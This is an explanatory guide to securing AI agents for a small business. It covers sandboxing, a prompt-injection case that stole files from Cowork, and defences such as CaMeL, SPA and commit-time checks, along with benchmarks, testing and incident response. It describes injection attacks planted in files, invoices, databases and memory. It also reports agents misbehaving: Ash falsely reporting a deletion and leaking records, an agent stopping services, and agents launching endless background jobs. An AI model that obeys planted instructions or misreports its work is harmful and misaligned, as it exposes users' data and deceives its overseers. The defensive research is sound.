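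The strength of the isolation depends on the product. In the ordinary chat service, Claude runs code on Anthropic's servers in a temporary container that can't reach the user's computer. Cowork, the agent for office workers, runs code in a virtual machine on the user's computer. The virtual machine can access only the folder the user has chosen, and the user's stored credentials stay outside the virtual machine. The user can make the folder read-only, or let Claude change files but not delete them.

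An outside researcher found a way around Cowork's network allowlist, which had to include Anthropic's servers because Cowork needs them to run. A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's other files to that account. The software filtering outgoing traffic checked only the destination, which was on the list. Anthropic now also checks the credential each request carries and rejects any that doesn't belong to the virtual machine Cowork runs in.

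Anthropic concluded that adding an address to an allowlist gives the agent access to every function available there. An owner who approves a file-sharing site therefore also approves uploads to anyone's account on that site, and approving a payment service may permit much more than refunds.

The standard isolation software held up, but the traffic checker that Anthropic built itself failed. A shop owner should therefore use a widely tested product rather than a homemade script. Isolation also causes problems. At first the whole agent ran inside Cowork's virtual machine, so Cowork was unusable if the machine failed to start. Anthropic then moved the agent's main loop outside and left only the code the agent runs inside. Companies also found that their security software couldn't monitor activity inside the virtual machine. Administrators can export its logs afterwards, but this doesn't let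 them watch it live.

Limits also have to stay switched on. OpenClaw's users can turn off its sandbox and its checks on who made a plugin, according to *Taming OpenClaw* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). In one of the paper's demonstrations, a request for a basic security check led the agent to change the firewall and stop services until nobody could reach the system, even though no attacker was involved. A rule that kept the agent away from the firewall would have been enough to prevent this.

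### Fixing the plan before the agent reads

Caps and allowlists reduce the damage a hijacked agent can do. Some research designs also try to prevent text written by outsiders from determining the agent's actions.

Suppose the candle shop's owner asks an agent to find the wax supplier's latest invoice and email the total to Dana, the shop's accountant. The invoice contains a hidden instruction to send the customer list to a stranger. An ordinary agent reads the invoice and then decides what to do next, so the instruction can affect that decision. A plan-first agent makes its decisions before it reads anything. Its planning model sees the owner's request and a description of the tools, and writes a plan:

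1. Find the newest invoice from the supplier's address.
2. Have a separate model, which has no tools, extract the total.
3. Look up Dana's address in the owner's contacts.
4. Send the total to that address.

Ordinary software carries out these steps. The hidden instruction may cause the model to extract the wrong total, but no step opens the customer list, and nothing in the invoice can add a step that does.

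A fixed plan doesn't protect the data used in its steps. If the owner had asked the agent to write to the billing address given in the invoice, an attacker who altered the invoice could choose the recipient without changing any of the steps.

### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in 2025, adds a check on those values. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains that the planning model writes its plan as a short Python program, which a special interpreter runs. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may see it, and carries these records along when the program combines values.

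In the example, separate records show that the total came from the supplier's email and Dana's address came from the contacts. Before sending the email, the interpreter checks both records against the rules for the email tool. The owner might require every recipient's address to come from the contacts or the owner's own request. Dana's address would meet that rule, but the interpreter would block an email to an address from the invoice, without having to assess whether the invoice looks suspicious.

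Researchers usually test such designs on AgentDojo, the set of simulated office and personal tasks. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan partway through. They built a harder set of 60 shopping, programming and household tasks that all require such changes. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) tested CaMeL on both benchmarks, using a larger AgentDyn set of 141 tasks. In the table, attack success is the share of attack cases in which the attacker's goal was reached, and the last column covers tasks without an attack.

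| Test and model | Attack success, without → with CaMeL | Tasks completed, without → with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o mini | 15.8% → 0.1% | 72.5% → 40.9% |
| AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 33.3% → 0.3% | 87.7% → 71.7% |
| AgentDyn (141 tasks), GPT-4o mini | 16.1% → 0.1% | 65.0% → 25.3% |
| AgentDyn (141 tasks), Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 30.9% → 0.2% | 79.0% → 49.4% |
| AgentDyn (60 tasks), GPT-4o | 37.8% → 0% | 53.3% → 0% |

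CaMeL completed none of the 60 original AgentDyn tasks with any of the four models in Li and colleagues' main comparison, because its program couldn't include steps that became apparent only after it was written. No attacks succeeded on those tasks either, but that is weak evidence of security when the agent completed none of them. The larger set may contain more tasks that an agent can plan in advance, which would explain the better results there.

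These models are old or small, and CaMeL reduces task completion less for stronger ones. In October 2026, Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models on 112 professional tasks that several agents shared. CaMeL reduced the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. CaMeL is also much slower than simple filters, according to *ToolFence* (2026), partly because the model has to write a whole program.

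Peters-Gill and colleagues also found a gap in CaMeL's protection when one agent gives orders to another. They demonstrated it with agents that were all running CaMeL. A coordinating agent received a summary of job applicants from a database and asked a second agent to send it to a colleague. Someone had planted an instruction in the database. The coordinator treated the summary as untrusted but included it in its written request, and the second agent treated the whole request as orders from its user. It sent the summary to the colleague and also emailed it to an outsider.

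The remedy is to send the instruction and the untrusted data separately and have the interpreter keep them from mixing. In tests on 949 attack cases per model, attackers reached their goal in an average of 12.9% of cases without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL on its own, and none with the separate channels. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, though a more inventive attacker might have done better. The tests used no rules about values, so they measure the effect of the fixed plan, not the check on recipients.

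### SPA

CaMeL's records cover a single request, but an agent with a memory may use an invoice days after reading it. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026), published in August, presents a design for this problem. Suppose the owner asks for the supplier's invoice on Monday, and on Tuesday asks for an email to Dana with "the total from yesterday". If Tuesday's planning model reads the stored invoice, the instruction hidden in it could again alter the agent's plan.

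SPA stores three things separately: the total, a description such as "total of the supplier's invoice", and a security label. Tuesday's planning model receives only the description. It can write a step that retrieves the total, but the software fetches the figure later and restores its label.

The label has two parts, one for how confidential the value is and one for how far the system trusts it. When a step combines values, the result is as confidential as the most confidential of them and only as trustworthy as the least trustworthy. A summary of a stranger's email is therefore no more trusted than the email. A step also inherits the label of any value that determines whether it runs. If the plan sends an email only when the invoice exceeds $500, the sending step inherits the invoice's low trust.

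Before any tool runs, a checker goes through the whole plan. Each tool has a maximum confidentiality level for what it may receive and a minimum level of trust. The checker rejects the plan if it finds a single violation, and the model doesn't get another try, because repeated attempts might find a way past the checker.

This strictness can prevent the agent from carrying out a reasonable request from the owner. If the email tool accepts only trusted input, SPA blocks an email sending Dana the total because the total came from outside, even though her address is trusted. Girrens and Wang suggest that later versions could set a separate requirement for each input, so that the recipient has to be trusted but the text doesn't.

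Researchers tested SPA with the small model GPT-5.4 nano on AgentDojo and on their own version of it, which spreads each task over several requests.

| Test | Attack success, fixed plan → plan with labels | Tasks completed, fixed plan → plan with labels |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 0.4% → 0.0% | 53.0% → 29.0% |
| Several requests | 0.3% → 0.2% | 62.5% → 35.3% |

Fixing the plan seems to have provided nearly all the protection, while the labels cut the number of completed tasks by almost half. The 0.2% attack success rate is about two of the 949 attack runs, and the benchmark counted two successes in runs where SPA had rejected the plan, so the real figure may be zero. But the attacks weren't a demanding test of memory. When the researchers let later planning models read the stored values, attack success rose only to 0.6%. The labels may be more useful against an attack designed to take effect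 days later, which nobody has yet tried on SPA.

### Checking permission at the last moment

An agent can also follow the right plan with outdated permission. Suppose the owner approves the email to Dana at 09:00, learns that Dana has left the accounting firm, and withdraws the approval at 09:05. An agent relying on the 09:00 approval still sends the email at 09:10.

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, July 2026) proposes a remedy called commit-time authorization. The service that carries out an action checks the permission in the same indivisible step, so nothing can change between the check and the action. For the email, the service would check that the approval is still in force, that it covers exactly this text and recipient, and that the facts it was based on are still true. It would also check that any earlier steps have finished and that nobody has cancelled the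 task.

All of these checks must apply to the same approval. Suppose the owner approves a first draft, approves a corrected second draft, and then withdraws the second approval. A carelessly written program might find that the first draft's approval is still in force and that the second draft is the current one, and so send the second draft without a valid approval. Santos-Grueiro's design rejects this combination, and computer-checked proofs show that it always does so if the service follows the design's assumptions.

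This problem has occurred in real products. Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories for since-fixed flaws in Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. In 12, the product did something that the approval hadn't covered. In the other five, the approval stayed in force after a change, such as someone rewriting an approved script. Thirteen of the 17 concern OpenClaw, so they are weak evidence of how common such flaws are in other products.

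The main test used 18 simulated business tasks and five models, all instructed to act only while their permission held. Each model had 36 runs in which something changed partway through. When the models were not told about the change, GPT-5.6 Sol completed an unauthorised action in 25 runs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 30. When they were told in time, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one run and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in none, but two weaker models still did so in 10 and 15. The service-side check allowed no unauthorised actions, but this result was guaranteed because the test used the same rule to decide which actions were unauthorised.

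The check didn't noticeably reduce usefulness on undisturbed tasks. In a coding test, three strong models published all 12 changes that still had permission. When a change no longer had permission, the service refused it, and in 11 of 12 cases the agent then published to a test site for which it had separate approval. The check added less than a millisecond on average to an operation that took about 50 milliseconds. It also blocked some legitimate work. Approvals tied to a whole record became invalid when someone edited an unrelated field, and when 16 workers tried to change the same record at once, only one succeeded.

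An owner can't add this check to Gmail, because the service that sends the email has to perform it. The shop's own software can approximate it by looking up the approval immediately before it sends anything, which leaves a gap of perhaps a fraction of a second instead of ten minutes.

### Harm that stays within the rules

Suppose an attacker changes the total on the invoice from $400 to $900. The agent follows its plan and writes to the right person, and its permission to do so is current, but it tells Dana the wrong amount. CaMeL can record that the figure came from an email, but Dana doesn't see that record. The software could add a note to the message, or compare the total with the shop's purchase order.

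A thief can also stay below a cap by being patient. If nobody checks the refunds, the candle shop's $250 daily cap still allows a thief to take $7,500 over 30 days, so a daily cap needs a monthly one as well. Neither cap would stop a thief who takes a single $28 refund each week.

All three research designs depend on whoever writes the rules to get them right, and a rule that seems sensible can easily be wrong. The owner might approve every address in the contacts without realising that the mail program adds people who write to the shop. An attacker who writes under Dana's name could then be added to the contacts as a second Dana, and the check on recipients would let the email go to the attacker.

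Fixed plans also work poorly for some jobs. If the owner says "Do what the accountant asks in her last email", the agent can't plan the steps until it reads the email. A plan can include alternatives, such as paying today if the invoice is overdue and waiting if it isn't, but then whoever writes the invoice can choose which one the agent follows. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering, and CaMeL permits it because the owner's request already allowed both outcomes.

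### Guarantees or layers

The argument for strict guarantees is that attackers can keep trying, and a rule that blocks unapproved recipients works as well on the thousandth attempt as on the first. The Forum accepts part of this argument and advises against relying on detection alone.

It also says that fixed controls alone may not balance security and usefulness well, and recommends combining them with classifiers. Deng and colleagues also favour layered defences, because no single barrier covers every stage of an attack on OpenClaw, which may begin in a plugin or a stored memory and do damage much later. The Forum's members sell agents and have an interest in keeping them useful, but CaMeL's score of zero on AgentDyn supports their concern about relying on fixed controls alone.

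Imperfect defences can also block legitimate work. In Li and colleagues' tests, two of three filters left agents almost unable to finish a task, because they removed honest instructions such as a checkout page's request to log in. A model trained to resist injections gave the best balance, completing 55% of the tasks but still letting the attacker succeed in 9% of attack cases. That rate would be far too high for an agent that can make payments.

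*When Tool Outputs Become Commands* proposes a compromise called SARA. The agent can read freely and change its plan, but once it has read something that urges an action, SARA checks each consequential step against the user's original request. In the four settings where SARA was compared with CaMeL, attacks succeeded in at most 0.63% of cases under SARA, and the agent completed 56% to 81% of its tasks, compared with 25% to 72% under CaMeL. SARA relies on a language model for these checks, so it offers no guarantee, and it roughly doubles the text the models process.

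An account owner is better off with strict rules where the steps are predictable and a mistake is expensive, as with refunds. The candle shop's reader and writer already follow a fixed plan in effect, and the main drawback is that the owner has to answer the messages that don't fit it. Product questions are less predictable, but the agent that answers them from the catalogue can do little harm, so a filter is enough.

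Simple limits should come first because they disrupt so little normal work. In Girrens and Wang's test, adding labels to a fixed plan stopped the last 0.4% of attacks but cut the number of completed tasks by nearly half. The shop's daily cap, by contrast, would have saved $11,600 over the worst weekend, and its customers would never notice it on a normal day.

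## Testing, monitoring and recovering the account

The candle shop's $250 daily cap works only if the payment software blocks any refund that would exceed it. A typo in one setting could disable the cap, and nobody would notice on a normal day because legitimate refunds rarely reach it. The owner should try to exceed each limit before launch, and keep records that would reveal a failure afterwards.

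### Tests before launch

The owner needs a test account with the same permissions as the real one. For the shop, that means a second social page, a spare mailbox, the payment service's test mode if it has one, and invented customers and orders. The agent should use the model, software and schedule it will have at launch. The test data should be about as large as the real data. Summer Yue's agent worked well on a small test inbox for weeks, then lost her instruction to wait when it moved to her larger real inbox.

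The first tests are actions that must fail:

| Forbidden action | What should stop it |
|---|---|
| Refund $51 without approval | The payment software |
| Pay a refund that takes the day's total above $250 | The payment software |
| Refund another customer's order | The check that the order belongs to the person asking |
| Read private messages with the posting agent's token | The social network, because the token lacks that scope |
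| Contact an unlisted internet address | The network allowlist |
| Add a scheduled job | The restricted user account that the agent runs under |

Each test has to reach the control it is meant to check. If the owner asks the agent to refund $51, the model may decline, in which case the owner learns nothing about the payment software. Whoever set up the harness should send the forbidden tool call directly to it, as a hijacked model would, then check the payment service's records. The test should also include a few permitted actions, because a broken connection would make every forbidden action fail even if the control didn't work.

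Next, a friend with no special access can send harmless test messages from an ordinary account. The friend might ask for an invented customer's address, request a refund on someone else's order, or ask the agent to include a particular word in tomorrow's post. They should try comments, private messages and product reviews, and repeat each request in a new conversation.

Repeating each test matters because a model may refuse a request once and grant it the next time. CAISI, the US government centre behind the AI Agent Standards Initiative, tried five attacks on an agent running on a 2024 model. According to CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the average success rate was 57% with one attempt and 80% with 25. The centre also recommends looking at each attack separately, since some do far more damage than others. The shop's agent would fail if it gave out one address, even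 after resisting nine requests for a silly word.

A clean result from a few test messages proves little. If the agent resists 20 independent messages, messages of that kind could still succeed about 14% of the time, because at that rate 20 failures in a row would happen about one time in 20. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 messages without a success. Tests of forbidden actions give better evidence, because ordinary software that blocks a $51 refund today should block it tomorrow, unless someone changes the software.

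In the last test, the owner revokes a token at the service during a test run and times how long the agent can keep acting. They should also use their phone to stop the agent, then check that the interrupted job sends an alert. A list of where to revoke each credential helps, so that nobody has to search for the right page during an attack.

The owner should repeat these tests after any change to the model, tools, permissions or agent software. For example, OpenClaw's August 2026 update replaced its whole scheduling system, so a test of the old timers would no longer be much use.

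### What AgentDojo measures

An owner choosing a model may see its score on AgentDojo, the benchmark used to test CaMeL and SPA. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) has four settings: an office workspace, the chat service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. Each attack case pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal. The user might want the cheapest top-rated hotel in London, while the attacker plants text in what the agent reads to make it book the most expensive one in Paris.

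AgentDojo produces three scores:

- benign utility, the share of users' tasks that the agent completes when nobody attacks it;
- utility under attack, the share of attack cases in which it completes the user's task without harmful side effects;
- targeted attack success rate, the share of attack cases in which the attacker's goal is reached.

The third score means little without the other two, since an agent that does nothing would resist every attack. Ordinary software checks most results by comparing the simulated mailbox or bank account before and after the run. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection that fooled the agent might fool the judge too. The first version of their benchmark had 629 attack cases, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports that it now has over 900.

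A good score on a fixed set of attacks doesn't show how an agent will cope with new ones. In CAISI's tests, AgentDojo's strongest standard attack succeeded in 11% of cases, but the strongest attack that testers developed for the model being tested succeeded in 81%. Current models are much more resistant, so the gap is more informative than either figure. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences and found that fixed benchmarks often greatly overstate how well defences work.

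The score also depends on how the hostile text reaches the model. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on AgentDojo, placing identical hostile text either in the result a tool returned or in the description that tells the model what the tool does. In 35 of the 78 possible pairs of models (44.9%), the model that was safer in one test was riskier in the other. Gemini 3 Flash's attack success rate rose from 8.8% with tool results to 74.6% with tool descriptions, while GPT-4.1's fell from 54.9% to 6.8%. Most models changed much less, and testing only tool results understated the worse of a model's two attack success rates by a median of 1.4 percentage points. But a headline score may cover only tool results, and an owner who installs tools from strangers has reason to care about tool descriptions too.

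AgentDojo's four settings don't include a public social page, and the benchmark can't test the shop's own tokens, caps or identity checks. A model with an excellent score can still do great damage if it holds the shop's main password. Strict limits reduce the possible damage, so even a model with a poor score can do well under them.

Benchmarks and competitions are more useful for ruling out weak models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which over 400 people made more than 250,000 attempts to hijack agents. They succeeded at least once against each of the 13 models, but far more often against some than others. Attacks that beat the more resistant models often worked on the weaker ones too, but not the other way round. A resistant model is therefore worth choosing, but the owner should still expect an attack to succeed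 eventually.

### What to record

For each action, the owner needs to know what started it, what the agent had read, what it did and who allowed it. A record of one refund might look like this:

| Item | Example | Where the record comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A private message arrived at 14:10 on Tuesday | The harness |
| Content read | That message's number and the order's | The harness |
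| Tool call | Refund $28 | The harness |
| Credential | The name of the refund key, never the key itself | The component that attaches the key |
| Approval | Not required: a first claim under $50 | The approval gate |
| Result | Paid at 14:11, with a payment number | The payment service |

Monitoring should not rely on the agent's own reports of its work. In *Agents of Chaos*, an agent called Ash disabled its email client and reported that it had deleted a secret message, but its owner found the message still on the email provider's website. In another conversation, Ash announced more than a dozen times that it had finished responding, then kept responding. Shapira and colleagues warn that people and other software may base later decisions on such false reports.

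The Frontier Model Forum suggests that future records could include the agent's rationale as well as its inputs and approvals. The rationale may help the owner work out what caused the agent's mistake, but the model writes it, so the log should store it separately from the recorded facts.

The owner should regularly compare the harness's log with the service's record. If the payment service lists a refund that the harness never sent, the owner, a colleague or a thief with a copied key must have made it. The harness's log alone can't reveal a stolen key, because the thief doesn't go through the harness.

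The agent must not be able to edit the log. Recording message ID numbers is also better than recording whole messages. Customers' messages could leak from the log, and if the owner asks an agent to summarise it, the agent will be exposed again to any hostile instructions in those messages and might follow them.

### Why misuse is hard to see

A misled agent still uses a valid token, so each log entry may look normal. The owner has to look for unusual patterns or compare each action with what the customer was entitled to.

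A company may not know that an employee has connected an agent. In September 2026, two weeks after Muse's launch, Columbus reported that Muse gives its user an audit trail of what it has done and plans to do. VentureBeat found nothing similar for the user's employer. Meta's launch documents described no console for administrators, no way to export the audit trail to a company's security software, and no connection to tools that block data leaks. The company therefore has to rely on the connected services' own records.

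VentureBeat also had Muse add a row to a live Google spreadsheet, which took nine seconds. The test used a personal account, so it doesn't show whether a company's controls would have detected the edit.

These signs should prompt a closer look at a social or business account:

| What the owner notices | What may have happened |
|---|---|
| Posts or replies at odd hours, or on unfamiliar subjects | Someone has hijacked the agent or copied its token |
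| More customers blocking or reporting the account | The agent is sending unwanted or abusive messages |
| Login codes or password-reset emails that nobody requested | Someone is trying to enter the account |
| A new connected app, page administrator or mail-forwarding rule | An intruder is preparing a way back in |
| Many refunds just below the limit | Someone has learned where the limit is |
| Approval requests that suddenly stop | The gate has failed, or someone has switched it off |

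All of these can have innocent causes. A colleague may have added the new app, and a bad batch of candles would lead to many refunds. Simple alerts still help. The shop normally issues about five refunds a day, so its software could message the owner when it issues an eighth in one day.

The owner can also add a fake customer to the order system, with an email address used nowhere else. No legitimate task involves that customer, so any message to the address is strong evidence of a leak.

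### The order of response

If the signs point to misuse, the owner should act before working out exactly what happened:

1. Stop the schedule and any run in progress. This takes seconds, and an agent that runs every half hour may otherwise act again during the investigation. The owner should pause the agent's machine and not delete it, because it holds evidence.
2. Revoke tokens, keys and sessions at each service, using a different device. Stopping the agent does nothing about a thief with a copied key.
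3. Check the recovery settings and connected applications, and remove anything unfamiliar. An intruder who has added a phone number or an app could otherwise return.
4. Preserve the logs. The owner should copy the harness's records, the services' records and the agent's memory, and take screenshots of any bad posts.
5. Clean or discard the agent's memory and task files. Planted instructions could otherwise hijack it again as soon as it restarts.
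6. Correct public posts. Deleting a false post isn't enough, because people who have already seen it need a correction.
7. Notify the people affected, with a plain account of what happened and what they should do.

The first three steps stop further harm. The logs come before the memory because the memory may be the only evidence of how the attack worked. Removing public posts can usually wait until the owner has regained control, since an intruder could publish them again, but a post that links to a scam should come down as soon as the owner has taken a screenshot and revoked the tokens. Legal deadlines for notification may start when the owner learns of a breach, so notification can't always be left until last.

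Second, the owner should revoke every credential the agent's machine could reach, even those that show no sign of misuse. MITRE (2026), an American nonprofit that catalogues attacks on AI systems, describes how a researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control pages open to the internet. The researcher could read credentials for various connected applications in the agents' configuration.

Discarding the agent's memory is usually safer than cleaning it. MITRE found that OpenClaw stored web pages, owners' commands and output from add-ons in the same way, without assigning them an expiry date or level of trust. An owner reading the memory can't tell which entries came from an attacker. MITRE also describes attacks that altered an agent's settings, so the owner should restore the settings from a copy made before the incident.

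Other agents may need the same treatment. In *Agents of Chaos*, an outsider got one agent to store a link to rules that the outsider could edit at any time, and the agent shared the link with a second agent without being asked. The study's agents also turned short requests into background programs with no end date, which could keep running after an agent's memory is cleaned.

Before restarting the agent, the owner should fix the weakness that allowed the attack, issue new tokens, preferably with fewer permissions, and repeat the pre-launch tests. The agent can then spend a week producing only drafts.

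Recovering an account does not undo all the harm. After Ash disclosed 124 email records to a researcher, its owner could not undo the disclosure. A business can replace a leaked password, but not a customer's medical history. X's *Automation rules* (2026) require apps that delete posts in bulk to warn users that the posts cannot be recovered, so an owner who might need them should keep a separate copy.

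### The platforms' rules

An agent can also get its owner's account suspended even when no attacker is involved. X's rules, updated in April 2026, make account holders "ultimately responsible" for what connected applications do. Meta's *Developer Policies* address the people who build or run the software, including owners who set up their own agents.

| Subject | X | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | An app must describe its automated actions and get express consent; pressing "allow" is not enough by itself | An app needs people's consent before it publishes or acts for them |
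| Public replies | Only to people who have invited contact, and one per interaction; AI reply bots need X's written approval | The general ban on spam and deception applies |
| Private messages | Only to people who have invited contact, with an easy way to opt out | Recipients must have opted in and can opt out; a business can normally write within 24 hours of their last contact |

X also requires automated accounts to carry an "Automated" label, name their operator in the profile and link to a human-managed account. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that in February 2026, X restricted automated replies through its API on most plans, but not ordinary automated posts.

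The candle shop's agent drafts replies to public comments, and X's rule on AI reply bots makes no exception for replies that a person checks, so the owner should ask X for approval first. If a customer writes on Instagram on Friday evening, the 24-hour period will have ended by Monday. Meta allows some kinds of later message, and the owner should find out which ones apply or answer those customers by hand.

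A platform's consent page may list a permission that its rules forbid apps to use automatically. X, for example, offers apps a permission to hide replies but forbids hiding them automatically. It also forbids automation that works through its website instead of its API, and may permanently suspend accounts that use it. An agent that works through a logged-in browser is therefore a poor choice for X, even if it makes no mistakes.

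Other networks have similar rules. Reddit began labeling the profiles of automated accounts "[App]" on 31 March 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026). ContentIn's *LinkedIn Automation vs MCP* (2026) quotes LinkedIn's ban on "bots or other unauthorized automated methods" for posting, commenting and messaging, and its warning that users of such tools may lose their accounts. ContentIn distinguishes these tools from approved apps that publish a member's own posts. Because ContentIn is building such an app, an owner should read LinkedIn's current terms before relying on the distinction.

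### Who answers for the agent's acts

Moltbook, the social network for agents, introduced new terms in March 2026, a few days after Meta bought it. Digital Today reported that the terms make users fully responsible for what their agents do. Such terms are a contract between a platform and its users. If an agent libels a stranger or leaks their address, the terms don't determine what that person can claim from the agent's owner, the software's maker or the platform.

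Shapira and colleagues use the case of Ash's email to show how hard it can be to assign blame. They leave open whether it falls on the person who asked for the deletion, the owner who set no access controls, the developers who gave the agent such wide powers, or the company that trained the model. The Frontier Model Forum calls agent security a shared responsibility of developers, deployers, toolmakers and users. That is a reasonable way to divide the work, but it doesn't settle who is legally liable when a customer is harmed.

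The law has begun to rule out the argument that the agent alone is to blame. In 2024, in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a tribunal in British Columbia held the airline liable for wrong advice from its website's chatbot and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A California law, AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still argue that they didn't cause the harm or that someone else shares the fault, so an owner who tested the agent and kept good logs is in a stronger position.

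A business may also have to report a leak of personal data. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, it normally has 72 hours after learning of a breach to tell the data-protection authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. It must also tell the people affected if the risk to them is high. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and requiring reports to the authority only for high-risk breaches, so a business should check which rules apply.

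Every US state has a breach-notification law. Many cover names combined with details such as Social Security or bank account numbers, so a leak of the candle shop's delivery addresses might not require notice in every state. One incident can require reports to several authorities, as when Meta notified Maine and Nebraska about the hijacked Instagram accounts. X also requires developers to tell it immediately about a breach involving its data. An owner should look up these duties before launch and keep the contact details for reporting with the list of places to revoke credentials.
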